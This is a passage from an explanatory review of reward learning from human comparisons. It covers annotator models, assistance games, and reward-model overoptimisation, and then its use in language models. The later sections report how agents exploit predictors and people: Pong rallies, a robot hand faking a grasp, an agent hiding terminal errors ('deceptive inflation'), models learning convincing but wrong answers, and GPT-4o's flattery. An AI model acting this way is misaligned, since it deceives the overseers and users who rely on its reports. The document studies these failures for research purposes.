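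On answers not used for fitting, the average loss was 0.57 for regret and 0.62 for summed reward, compared with 0.69 for predicting 50% every time. These losses correspond to giving the actual answer a probability of about 57%, 54% and 50%. Regret is clearly better, but neither predicts individual answers well. Part of the loss is unavoidable, because the loss on a tie is at least 0.69 under any model. Among pairs with the same difference in summed reward, people's choices still varied with how much each van's prospects had improved, which summed reward can't explain.

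The regret model helped most when there were few answers. With about 18 to 90 answers, it led to a nearly optimal policy more often than the summed-reward model did. Both models always led to one with 181 or more answers, so on this small task the wrong assumption mostly increased the number of answers needed. The researchers had also collected some of the pairs specifically to help the summed-reward model, which did worse than random behaviour without them.

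Regret is harder to compute because it depends on the best possible behaviour under each candidate reward. Knox and colleagues approximated this using a stored set of policies and a reward that was a weighted sum of known features. Contrastive Preference Learning also assumes that people judge by regret, but it avoids the calculation by training the policy directly.

### When the annotator is wrong about the environment

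The regret model also assumes that people can recognise the best behaviour when they see it. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, object that people often want an AI system's help because they can't. They imagine a robot that should quickly reach a treasure on a grid, and a person who approves of moving left because they wrongly believe that a robot leaving the grid on the left reappears on the right. A system that assumes the person understands the grid will conclude that there is something valuable on the left.

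They propose scoring a clip by its reward plus the future the person expects afterwards:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t,a_t) + V(s_T)$$

$V$ need not be accurate. The system learns $r$ and $V$ together from the comparisons, so $V$ can contain the mistaken belief about the left edge without distorting the goal in $r$. Marklund and Van Roy proved that this separation works if a reward can express the person's preferences and the person prefers whichever clip leads to the better imagined future.

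For the two cars, this gives a third prediction:

| Model of the annotator | Far car, approaching | Near car, driving away | Chance of choosing the far car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summed reward | −3 | −3 | 50% |
| Regret, sign reversed | 0 | −6 | 99.8% |
| Reward plus expected future | −10 | −8 | 12% |

The last row assumes that the person expects both cars to take the best route from now on, so the near car is still in the better position. A person who expected it to keep driving away would give it a much lower score. The three models measure different things: what happened in the clip, how good the decisions were, and how promising the situation is now. Knox and colleagues suspect that training and the interface influence which one a person judges. The 2017 instructions told annotators to ignore lives left over and levels already reached, which pushed them towards judging what happened in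 the clip.

Marklund and Van Roy tested their model only on simulated people. Two shared the goal of sending a robot to one corner of a 5-by-5 grid, but only one believed that the robot could pass through the outer walls and emerge on the opposite side. The system recovered the same reward from both, but needed about 15,000 comparisons for reasonable accuracy. At four seconds per comparison, a person would take almost 17 hours to provide enough answers for the system to learn 25 numbers. Learning was faster when both clips in a comparison ended in the same place, because $V$ then cancels out, but an agent with many joints rarely ends two clips in the same position.

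The model can also handle people who judge by summed reward, since $V$ can be zero. Like the other two models, it fails for people who judge by regret and misunderstand the environment. Marklund and Van Roy cite the 2017 predictors as evidence that people consider the future, because those predictors learned to reward behaviour leading up to success. However, predictors trained on synthetic labels did the same.

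### When annotators disagree

Most systems pool several people's answers and train one predictor on them. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects the answers but is missing from the predictor's input, such as who is answering, which criterion they have in mind and what mood they are in.

In their main example, a chatbot helps students apply to college, and its developer asks users whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a US grant for students from low-income families. Suppose 80% of users are well off and find the information a slight nuisance, worth −1, while for the other 20% it is worth 10. The average value of showing it is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2. But 80% of the answers are against showing it, so the predictor gives showing it a reward 1.39 lower than leaving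 it out. If the information were worth 1,000 to the poorer students, the answers and the predictor would be the same.

In the earlier results of Skalse and colleagues, a system could infer the strength of a preference from how often an annotator chose each clip. That inference fails when several people answer, because an 80% share can come from one person with a mild preference or from a divided group in which everyone is certain. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the options' average value from comparisons alone when hidden context affects the answers. The usual method still ranks options by average value if people's deviations from the average follow the same pattern for every option, as when annotators make random errors of similar size.

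In general, the predictor ranks options by how often people choose them over each alternative, on average. Voting theorists call this a Borda count. Suppose 60% of annotators rank three clips A, B, C from best to worst, and 40% rank them B, C, A. The table shows how often each clip wins if the system asks about every pair equally often.

| Clip | Honest answers | First group claims that C is better than B |
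|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 60% |
| B | 70% | 40% |
| C | 20% | 50% |

If annotators answer honestly, B gets the highest reward, even though 60% of them prefer A to B. B leads because it easily beats C, so the result depends on which clips are compared. The larger group can give its favourite the highest reward by lying about B and C. Hired contractors have little reason to do this, but users who will have to live with the trained system might.

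A Borda count also gives less weight to extreme preferences than an average would. This hurts the poorer students in the example, but Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that catering to whoever feels most strongly can be dangerous too.

Their own method doesn't resolve such conflicts but makes them visible. The predictor outputs a range of possible values for each option instead of one number. In one version, the range is a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and the probability that people prefer $a$ to $b$ is

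$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_a-\mu_b}{\sqrt{\sigma_a^2+\sigma_b^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means are 1 apart, this gives 92% when both standard deviations are 0.5, and 64% when both are 2. The network can distinguish a controversial option from a mediocre one because the controversial one divides people against almost every alternative, while the mediocre one reliably loses to good options.

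The researchers tested this on a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic, in which people had compared chatbot responses. Half of the judgments were about which response was more helpful and half about which was less harmful, but the data given to the predictor did not mark which was which. They then gave the predictor pairs of responses, one safe and one harmful, in which the harmful one came from a chatbot responding to a trick prompt. The last two rows of the table are for a version of the method that assigns a probability to each of several fixed values.

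| Predictor | Prefers the harmful response | Correctly picks the more helpful response on ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness answers only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness answers only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, one number per response | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, range of values, using the average | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Both, range of values, using the low end | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The improvement came from scoring each response by the bottom 1% of its range, which penalises responses that are good by one standard and bad by another. A predictor that learned a range but didn't use it this way did slightly worse than the ordinary predictor. The researchers tested only the predictors' choices and did not train a chatbot on them.

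More recent work removes some of the hidden context when collecting the answers. Freeform Preference Learning, for example, has annotators judge each criterion separately and stores the criterion with the answer. A system could also store the annotator's identity, but somebody would still have to decide how much each annotator's preferences count.

### Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

Instead of settling on one reward, an agent can treat the goal as unknown and keep learning about it while it acts. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe this as a game between a human and a robot. It consists of:

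- a set of situations $s$, and rules for how they change when the two players act
- a set of actions for the human, $a^H$, and one for the robot, $a^R$
- a description of the goal, $\theta$, which only the human knows
- a reward $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$, which both players receive
- starting probabilities for the situation and for $\theta$, which both players know
- a discount factor

The robot watches what the human does and updates its beliefs about $\theta$. Because the players share the reward, both gain when the human teaches and the robot learns.

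In the paper's example, a human and a robot make paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ and a staple $1-\theta$, with $\theta$ anywhere between 0 and 1. The human goes first and makes two items. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. Suppose $\theta$ is 0.49, so staples are worth slightly more. If the human does what is best in the first round, she makes two staples, worth 1.02. The robot infers that she prefers staples and makes 90, worth 45.9. If she instead makes one of each, worth 1.00, the robot can infer that she values both about equally and make 50 of each, worth 50. She loses 0.02 in the first round and gains 4.1 in the second.

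A robot using ordinary inverse reinforcement learning would misread this example, because the method assumes the human is showing the best behaviour for its own sake. The example also works only if the robot knows the human is teaching. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues leave open how two independent players would arrive at matching strategies.

Christiano and colleagues describe their 2017 method as a special case of this game, in which the human can act only by stating preferences. In those terms, $\theta$ is the reward behind the annotator's answers, the human's actions are the key presses, and the robot's actions include its behaviour and the clips it shows. But the 2017 system doesn't play the game optimally. It requests preferences on a fixed schedule, and the agent maximises the average of three predictors without accounting for the possibility of learning more.

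Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that once a robot will receive no more information, it can do no better than act on its average estimate of the reward. Remaining uncertain is therefore useful only while the robot can still learn from someone. During that time, it can gain by asking, waiting or choosing an action that is easy to undo.

### What it costs to keep the goal open

The robot has to plan over everything the human might want, and the human's choices depend in turn on what the robot believes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that this planning problem is far easier than the general problem of two players with private information, but it is still hard. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) cut the computation by an exponential factor and dropped the requirement that the human act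 perfectly rationally. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026), which uses the more common name for these games, still describes finding the best pair of strategies as intractable in general, and proposes learning methods for a subclass in which the players communicate.

The robot also needs a model of how people with a given goal behave. In *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019), simulated people were still learning which options they liked while a robot tried to help them. A robot with the right model of their learning improved their results. A robot that assumed they already knew what they wanted and only occasionally chose wrong left them worse off than no help at all in all but one of the cases tested.

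Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, were the first to scale up the approach. Earlier studies had used around ten possible goals or fewer, whereas their assistant helps a person build a house in a version of Minecraft with more than $10^{400}$ possible goals. Only the person sees the plan of the house. Both players receive a reward of 1 when placing or removing a block brings the building closer to the plan, and −1 when it doesn't.

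If the assistant assigns probability $p$ to a block being right, placing it is worth $p - (1-p) = 2p-1$ on average, so it should place the block only when $p$ exceeds one half. An assistant trained with PPO learned to place almost no blocks, because most of those it placed early in training were wrong. AssistanceZero instead trains a network to predict the person's next action and the block at each position in the plan. It then uses these predictions to search through possible sequences of moves, as AlphaZero does in chess.

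The researchers needed a simulated person to train the assistants. Programs that built as efficiently as possible predicted real people badly, and programs that imitated people built too slowly. The best model combined imitation with planning. The table shows results with this simulated person on houses not used in training.

| Assistant | Building actions by the simulated person | Share of the house built by the assistant |
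|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | – |
| Predicts what a builder would do next | 240 | 2% |
| The same, then trained to imitate an expert helper | 241 | 3% |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 26% |

Real players rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the assistant that imitated an expert and 4.0 for a human expert. With AssistanceZero's help, they needed significantly fewer actions than when they built alone. Players were impressed that it learned from corrections. When someone removed one or two wrong blocks, it removed the others.

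This is good evidence that an assistant can act usefully without knowing the goal, but not that assistance games work better than learning from comparisons, because Laidlaw and colleagues didn't test a system trained on comparisons. They argue that people would struggle to judge single actions, more than half of which are movements. The 2017 method avoids this by comparing clips. The imitating assistant was also a weak baseline, because it had only nine recorded sessions of expert help to learn from, while AssistanceZero could practise with the simulated person.

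AssistanceZero also had a hand-written reward. During training, the program had the plan of each house and could count the correct blocks. An assistance game leaves open which goal the person has, but somebody must first describe the possible goals and how to score each one. For a backflip, that would mean writing a reward by hand, which comparisons were meant to avoid. An agent trained from comparisons can work alone, but it pursues whatever reward it learned, including the parts that no answer determined. Assistance games suit tasks where the possible goals are easy to describe, the person stays involved, and the agent can observe what they do.

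Laidlaw and colleagues suggest extending their method to chatbots by having one language model play the user and another judge whether the chatbot completed the task. They expect this would give the chatbot less incentive to deceive than rewarding it for human approval, because fooling the simulated user would not fool the judge. But the chatbot would still train on a learned judge's verdicts and could exploit that judge's mistakes.

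## How agents exploit errors in the predictor and in the human

An agent pursues whatever the predictor rewards, including behaviour that the people who set the task did not want. Researchers call this reward hacking. The predicted reward can be too high for two reasons: the predictor may be wrong about what the annotator would say, or the annotator may be wrong about what the agent did. Let $\hat r$ be the predicted reward, $r_H$ the reward behind the annotator's actual judgments, and $r^*$ the reward behind the judgments they would make if they knew everything relevant. Then

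$$\hat r - r^* = (\hat r - r_H) + (r_H - r^*)$$

where the first bracket is the predictor's error and the second is the human's. More comparisons can shrink the predictor's error, but they leave the human's where it was.

### How an agent finds overrated behaviour

A predictor that is accurate on the clips people compared can still mislead an agent. It happens in steps:

1. The predictor learns from clips of the agent's current behaviour, so its errors on similar behaviour are small.
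2. On unfamiliar behaviour its output depends on how the network generalises. Some of its estimates are too high and others too low.
3. Training moves the policy towards the behaviour with the highest predicted reward, which includes behaviour the predictor overrates. The agent drops behaviour the predictor underrates.
4. The agent now behaves less like the clips people compared, so the errors grow. Without new comparisons nothing corrects them, and the policy keeps moving.

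This happens even when the predictor's errors average zero. Suppose 100 behaviours are equally good and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The behaviour the predictor rates highest will be overrated by about 2.5 on average.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, work out how much of a predicted gain is real when the errors are independent of the true reward and both follow bell curves. The real share is

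$$\frac{\text{Var}(\text{true reward})}{\text{Var}(\text{true reward}) + \text{Var}(\text{error})}$$

If the two variances are equal, half the predicted gain is real. If the error has nine times the variance, a tenth of it is. The agent improves in both cases, so random error alone can't explain why agents get worse. The errors also have to favour bad behaviour. Gao and colleagues give the example of a predictor trained only on answers where longer was better, which therefore rewards length even where it doesn't help.

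*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) has a small numerical example. A model can produce three outputs with true qualities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. It produces each of the first two 49% of the time and the third 2% of the time. The predicted reward is 0.6 times the quality plus 0.4 times an irrelevant feature. Suppose this feature is 1 for the third output and 0 for the others. The predicted rewards are then 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64, so the worst output gets the highest predicted reward.

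Training changes the original policy $\pi_0$ to

$$\pi(z) \propto \pi_0(z)\,\exp\!\big(\hat r(z)/\lambda\big)$$

where a smaller $\lambda$ means that the policy pursues the reward harder. The table measures how far the policy has moved by the KL divergence, which is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_0)$ over the new policy's outputs.

| Training | Chance of the worst output | KL divergence | Average predicted reward | Average true quality |
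|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 0 | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| $\lambda = 0.1$ | 9% | 0.32 | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| $\lambda = 0.02$ | 86% | 3.05 | 0.63 | 0.47 |

Moderate training helps, because between the two common outputs the predictor prefers the right one. Harder training finds the rare output that it overrates.

### Pong rallies and frozen predictors

Christiano and colleagues saw this in Pong when they collected all the comparisons at the start of training. Some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and repeated the same sequence of events in extremely long rallies. The researchers attributed this to the predictor having captured only part of the true reward, because the agent later reached situations that the early clips didn't cover. Early Pong agents lose almost every point, so those clips probably showed many lost points and very few won ones. Leike and colleagues say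 the same agent found that hitting the ball back and forth was better than winning or losing a point.

An agent can exploit a predictor even when the predictor was trained on comparisons from a whole successful run. Ibarz and colleagues took the predictor from their best run of each Atari game, froze it, and used it to train a new agent from scratch. Even though the new agent had a finished predictor from its first step, it did not do significantly better in any game than agents trained alongside a changing predictor. It did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where the predicted reward rose dramatically while the game score collapsed.

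The published curves show only one run per game, but bad luck is an unlikely explanation for the pattern, since the predicted reward was rising. The frozen predictor had been corrected only along the path that one agent took, and a new agent could take a different one. Ibarz and colleagues think that a predictor's inaccuracy over short stretches, as in Q\*bert, makes it exploitable in games where an agent can benefit from badly timed rewards. For example, a predictor that gives reward slightly too early may reward an agent that never finishes the task.

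### Overoptimisation curves

Gao and colleagues measured how the true reward rises and falls as a language model is optimised more strongly against a fixed predictor. Human labels would have been too expensive, so they used a predictor with 6 billion parameters in place of people and treated its scores as the true reward. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, which the researchers used to train and test smaller predictors of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised language models against the smaller predictors, using either reinforcement learning or best-of-$n$ sampling, which leaves the model unchanged, generates $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest predicted reward.

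With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, the true reward followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the predictor and the method. For best-of-$n$, the true reward peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$. If $\alpha$ were 1 and $\beta$ 0.25, the peak would be at $d = 2$, a KL divergence of 4, which corresponds to choosing from about 147 responses. Choosing from more would lower the true reward. Gao and colleagues settled on the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it correctly predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$.

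Larger predictors and more comparisons both raised the true reward, though with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the predictors were hardly better than chance. A larger language model did not exploit the predictor more than a smaller one, but Gao and colleagues compared only two sizes. They also warned that the curves might not hold for models that can deliberately manipulate the predictor, which theirs could not.

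The problem also occurs without a separate predictor. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train a language model directly on comparisons, with quality judged by GPT-4. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports the same pattern when the reward comes from rubrics (written lists of criteria). On medical questions unlike those used in training, the true score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the score used for training kept rising to 72%.

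The decline is common but not inevitable, because the damage depends on which behaviour the predictor's errors favour. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a predictor that is wrong by the same constant everywhere still ranks every output correctly, so optimising it does no harm.

### How much optimisation a set of comparisons can support

Gao and colleagues didn't find a clean rule for how the curves depend on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They treat responses as independent draws from a bell curve of true reward with standard deviation $\sigma$, and prove that the gain over the original policy is at most

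$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $K$ is the KL divergence allowed, $M$ the number of comparisons, and $p$ the chance that any given response is relevant to the current prompt. The second term has a simple explanation. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses and reveal nothing about any others, so the policy can do no better than pick the best relevant response among those. The best of many draws from a bell curve improves very slowly as the number of draws grows.

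In practice, $K$ should grow roughly as $\log(pM)$. A tighter limit wastes information in the comparisons, and a looser one lets the agent exploit errors. The formula also implies that the benefit of collecting more comparisons shrinks quickly, since going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the ceiling by only about 40%.

Aouad and colleagues tested the rule over that range, using a 70-billion-parameter predictor in place of the human and training smaller predictors on its answers. For the smallest predictor, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in the best achievable reward and $\log M$ explained 99.0%, too small a difference to show which fits better. For the larger ones, $\sqrt{\log M}$ fitted significantly better. Both fitted far better than growth in proportion to $M$ or $\sqrt{M}$. The proof assumes that nobody uses earlier answers to decide what to compare next, so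 it doesn't cover online feedback, where the comparisons depend on the agent's current behaviour.

### Correcting the predictor during training

Online feedback interrupts the process at its last step. When the agent moves to behaviour that the predictor overrates, that behaviour appears in the next clips, annotators reject it, and the predictor lowers its reward. Ibarz and colleagues found persistent reward hacking only with frozen predictors. With online feedback, the score sometimes dropped for a while as the predicted reward rose, especially when the labels contained mistakes, but the score then recovered.

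In the experiments with people, annotators labelled new clips about every six hours, during which the agent took about 1.2 million steps. The agent can therefore learn to rely on an exploit before new labels correct it.

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) measured how repeated feedback affects a small language model. In each of four rounds, they collected new comparisons of the latest model's responses, trained a new predictor and trained the model further. A larger predictor again took the place of the human. After one round, models that had moved far from the original (a KL divergence above about 200) scored below zero on the true reward. After four rounds, models that had moved that far still scored above zero. Most of the gains came in the first three rounds, and a little overoptimisation remained at the end.

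Training each predictor on the comparisons from all rounds worked better than using only the latest ones. Restarting the language model from its original state each round was also safer than continuing from the previous round, because a model that had already overoptimised had lost much of its randomness, and training with later predictors often didn't restore it. The 2017 system never restarts its policy, so it depends on exploits being caught early.

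Gao and colleagues had predicted diminishing returns from additional rounds. If their formula for reinforcement learning holds in every round, splitting the same total distance $d$ into $k$ rounds adds $\beta d \log k$ to the final reward. Going from one round to two then adds as much as going from two to four.

### Limiting how far the policy moves

Developers of language models usually also subtract a penalty from the reward:

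$$\hat r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response, and $\beta$ the weight of the penalty (not the $\beta$ in the curves). The penalty is high for responses that the original model would rarely have written, for which the predictor also has the least training data. Averaged over responses, the penalty is $\beta$ times the KL divergence, so $\beta$ plays the same role as $\lambda$ in the example with three outputs.

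The evidence for the penalty is weaker than its popularity suggests. Gao and colleagues found that it had the same effect as stopping the training early, because the true reward at any given distance from the original model was the same with or without it. They cautioned that this could depend on their settings. Early stopping is still useful, but somebody has to know when to stop, and the predicted reward doesn't show when the true reward has peaked.

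Such a limit is also useful only when the original policy is worth staying close to. A language model that already writes sensible answers starts with such a policy, but Hopper starts with a random one that is very far from doing a backflip. Online feedback therefore matters more for robots and games trained from scratch.

### Using several predictors

An ensemble can make the agent cautious about behaviour on which its members disagree. Averaging their outputs, as the 2017 system does, makes the agent only mildly cautious. If three predictors give a step 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, the average is still 0.6. Taking the lowest value gives 0.1, so the agent will favour other behaviour. RUNE instead gives a bonus for disagreement, which makes sense while someone is still answering questions, but penalising disagreement makes sense after the questions have stopped.

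Coste and colleagues (2023) proposed combining ensembles with this kind of cautious training in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. Wolf and colleagues combined the predictors from successive rounds. With predictors of 70 million parameters, averaging brought no significant gain over using the newest one alone. With 160 million parameters, using either the average or the lowest of the predictors' values improved results substantially, nearly matching a single predictor trained on all the comparisons.

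Members of an ensemble usually learn from the same answers, so they can all overrate the same behaviour. When they do, neither the average nor the minimum of their scores reveals the error. If the annotator was fooled, every member will learn the mistake.

### The false grasp

OpenAI described such a case in 2017. A simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp an object, and people judged its attempts from video. The hand learned to place itself between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to grasp it.

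The predictor was correct here, since people did approve of the fake grasp. Online feedback can't fix this, because people also approve of each new clip of the fake grasp, which reinforces the high reward the predictor gives to faking. Collecting many answers mostly cancels out annotators' random errors, but not an error that everyone makes because of the same illusion.

Annotators can also reward unwanted behavior without being fooled. In Ibarz and colleagues' experiments with Pong and Breakout, the annotators valued hitting the ball above scoring. Dropping the ball therefore sometimes became worthwhile for the agent, because the restart offered an easy hit. The annotators' judgments of single clips were reasonable, but together they rewarded behavior nobody would have asked for. The reward pits in Montezuma's Revenge arose in a similar way.

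OpenAI dealt with the false grasp by drawing thick white lines in the scene, which made depth easy to judge. This addressed the cause, since the annotators were misled only because the image was flat. OpenAI published no measurements of how well this worked, and the designers had to notice the false grasp before they could add the lines.

### A formal account of hidden behaviour

Lang and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse what happens when the annotator sees only part of what the agent does. The annotator has to guess the rest, and scores the behaviour by the total reward they expect given what they saw. If $o$ is what they saw and $G(\tau)$ is the true total reward of a run $\tau$, the agent learns to maximise

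$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,G(\tau) \mid o\,\big]$$

where the expectation follows the annotator's beliefs, which may be wrong. The agent can raise this value by doing better work or by changing what the annotator sees.

In the paper's examples, an agent works in a user's terminal while a person reads the log. Suppose the agent has to install a program, and success is worth 10 and failure 0. The agent can hide error messages or print a long report that proves success but adds clutter, which lowers the value to the user by 1. The person believes that 20% of clean logs hide a failure, so they value a clean log at 8.

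| What happened | What the log shows | True value | Value to the person reading it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | Nothing unusual | 10 | 8 |
| Success | Long report | 9 | 9 |
| Failure | Error message | 0 | 0 |
| Failure | Nothing unusual, error hidden | 0 | 8 |

After a failure, the agent does best by hiding the error so that the person overestimates the result. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. They also describe overjustification, where an agent that has succeeded prints the report to avoid being underrated, even though the user would be better off without it.

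More suspicion of clean logs weakens the agent's incentive to hide errors but strengthens its incentive to print reports. With less suspicion, the reverse happens. If the person believed that only 5% of clean logs hid a failure, they would value a clean log at 9.5, and the agent would stop printing reports but gain even more from hiding errors. A log that always recorded errors would solve both problems, again by giving the annotator a better view.

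### More convincing without being more correct

With language models, the annotator may see the whole response and still lack the time or knowledge to check it. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether models learn to exploit this during training. They trained one model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. Then 35 people had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program. The judges didn't know whether a response came from a model before or after training.

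Wen and colleagues used two predictors for the questions, one trained on human judgments of similar answers and the other on general preferences between chatbots. The last two columns of the table show how often people accepted a wrong response.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong but accepted, before | Wrong but accepted, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, specific predictor | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
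| Questions, general predictor | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three. The trained models invented more convincing evidence and contradicted themselves less. Their wrong programs were harder to read and often passed every test the judges wrote. These judges spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and still made more mistakes.

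However, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) attributes much of the result to major bugs in the code. In the version with the specific predictor, the passages were cut so short that more than 85% of the examples lacked the information needed to answer. A model that can't find the right answer can earn reward only by being persuasive. When the critics reran the version with the general predictor, with the bugs fixed and a newer model, training greatly improved correctness.

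Chandna and colleagues did not rerun the programming experiment, but it too has a weakness as evidence about human feedback. Its reward came from the two easiest tests for each problem, which Wen and colleagues chose to imitate how people check programs. Training on two easy tests will produce programs that pass easy tests. The experiment does show that real people with ten minutes miss the same faults as those tests, but not that a reward learned from their judgments would have led the model to write such programs. Chandna and colleagues don't dispute that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead, but how strongly that incentive affects models in ordinary training remains open.

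### The flattering GPT-4o update

A commercial product provides stronger evidence that approval can mislead training. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made the model flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel anger and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened.

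The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This and other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

The users who pressed the buttons probably reported accurately what they liked. But users can mistake a pleasant answer for a useful one when they read it, and the harm from bad encouragement comes later, when they may not connect it to the answer.

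Collecting new human feedback did not prevent the release. OpenAI had tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some of its expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no test for flattery in its release process and went with the users' response. It later described this decision as "the wrong call". By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see from early usage and feedback that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

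People did eventually catch the problem, but only those who were looking at the model's general behaviour or had seen more of it. OpenAI has since committed to testing for flattery before a release and to allowing concerns about a model's behaviour to block a release even when user tests look good. The post-mortem is OpenAI's account of its own failure and gives no figures for how much each change contributed.

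### Helping the annotator judge

White lines can help people judge depth, but no aid that simple will show them whether a 200-line program is correct. According to Wen and colleagues, language models could help human judges by splitting a task into parts that are easier to check, writing test cases, criticising a response, or debating each other in front of the judge. They note that researchers had rarely tested such help on subtle, misleading errors, which are the ones that matter here.

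The paper's results give some reason to think better judging would work. Models trained on actual correctness became more correct, and their remaining mistakes misled people far less often. This training needs a reliable way to check correctness, such as the full set of tests used for the programs, and most tasks don't have one.

Wen and colleagues also tried to detect wrong programs from the model's internal activity. Other researchers had deliberately trained a model to write faulty code, and an earlier version of this technique scored 99.3% at catching it, where guessing gives 50%. On Wen and colleagues' model, the technique did little better than guessing. A detector that works on deliberate deception may therefore miss errors that a model has learned to make convincing.

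## Use in language models, three-dimensional game worlds and real robots

The agents of 2017 started from random behaviour. Most later systems start from an agent that has already learned to behave sensibly from text or from recordings of people, so the human judgments only have to improve that behaviour.

### From clips to whole answers

OpenAI brought the method to language models in three papers. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) applied it to GPT-2, a model that had learned to continue text from the web. GPT-2 learned to write in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style from about 5,000 human comparisons. Training it to summarise articles took 60,000, and it mostly copied sentences from the source. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) worked more closely with their annotators,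 and people preferred their models' summaries of Reddit posts to those written by humans. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) extended the method to general requests in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. Contractors ranked four to nine answers to each prompt, so each ranking gave up to 36 comparisons. People preferred the answers of the resulting model, InstructGPT, to those of GPT-3, even when InstructGPT had 1.3 billion parameters and GPT-3 had 175 billion.

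These projects kept the reward predictor and trained the language model with PPO, a policy-gradient algorithm. Comparisons became easier because a language model can write two answers to the same prompt, whereas the 2017 annotators often had to compare clips that began in different situations. Annotators also judge complete answers, so the predictor gives one reward at the end, without having to identify which part of the answer led to it. The learning algorithm still has to distribute that reward across the words.

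Developers also add the penalty for moving away from the original model, and Asghari and colleagues use a looser version of it. Their penalty pulls the model's weights $\theta$ towards an anchor, a running average of its own recent weights:

$$\bar\theta_{t+1} = \eta\,\bar\theta_t + (1-\eta)\,\theta_{t+1}$$

When $\eta$ is 0.99, for example, the anchor covers roughly the last hundred updates, so the model can change a lot during training, but only gradually.

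The same team also trained the model directly on the choices, without a predictor. Their best version improved somewhat on the offline method but was not competitive with online training that used a predictor. The result comes from one team using simulated choices, but it suggests why developers might still use a predictor even though it adds a network.

### Rewards that a program can check

In mathematics and programming, a program can often score a model's work without predicting anyone's judgment, by comparing the final answer with the known one or running the model's code on a set of tests. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a model that learned to reason from rewards based on such checks. DeepSeek left learned predictors out of that training because it found that a model can exploit them during large-scale reinforcement learning. It used them in a later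 stage, for general requests where no program can decide which answer is better.

Other companies' documents also mention learned or human signals alongside newer ones. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 (2025) lists human feedback among its training techniques. OpenAI's account of the flattering GPT-4o update describes several reward signals, including one from users' ratings. Work by Asghari and colleagues in 2026 shows that Google DeepMind was still trying to reduce the resources needed to train learned predictors. These documents don't give the weight of each signal, so they don't establish whether learned predictors are now a large or a small part of training.

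A checkable reward is a kind of hand-written reward and has the same weakness, since it measures only what somebody thought to check. Wen and colleagues' programs, for example, passed easy tests but were still wrong. Checkable rewards work best where a correct result is nearly all that matters. A test can show that a program sorts a list, but not that an explanation of the program suits a beginner.

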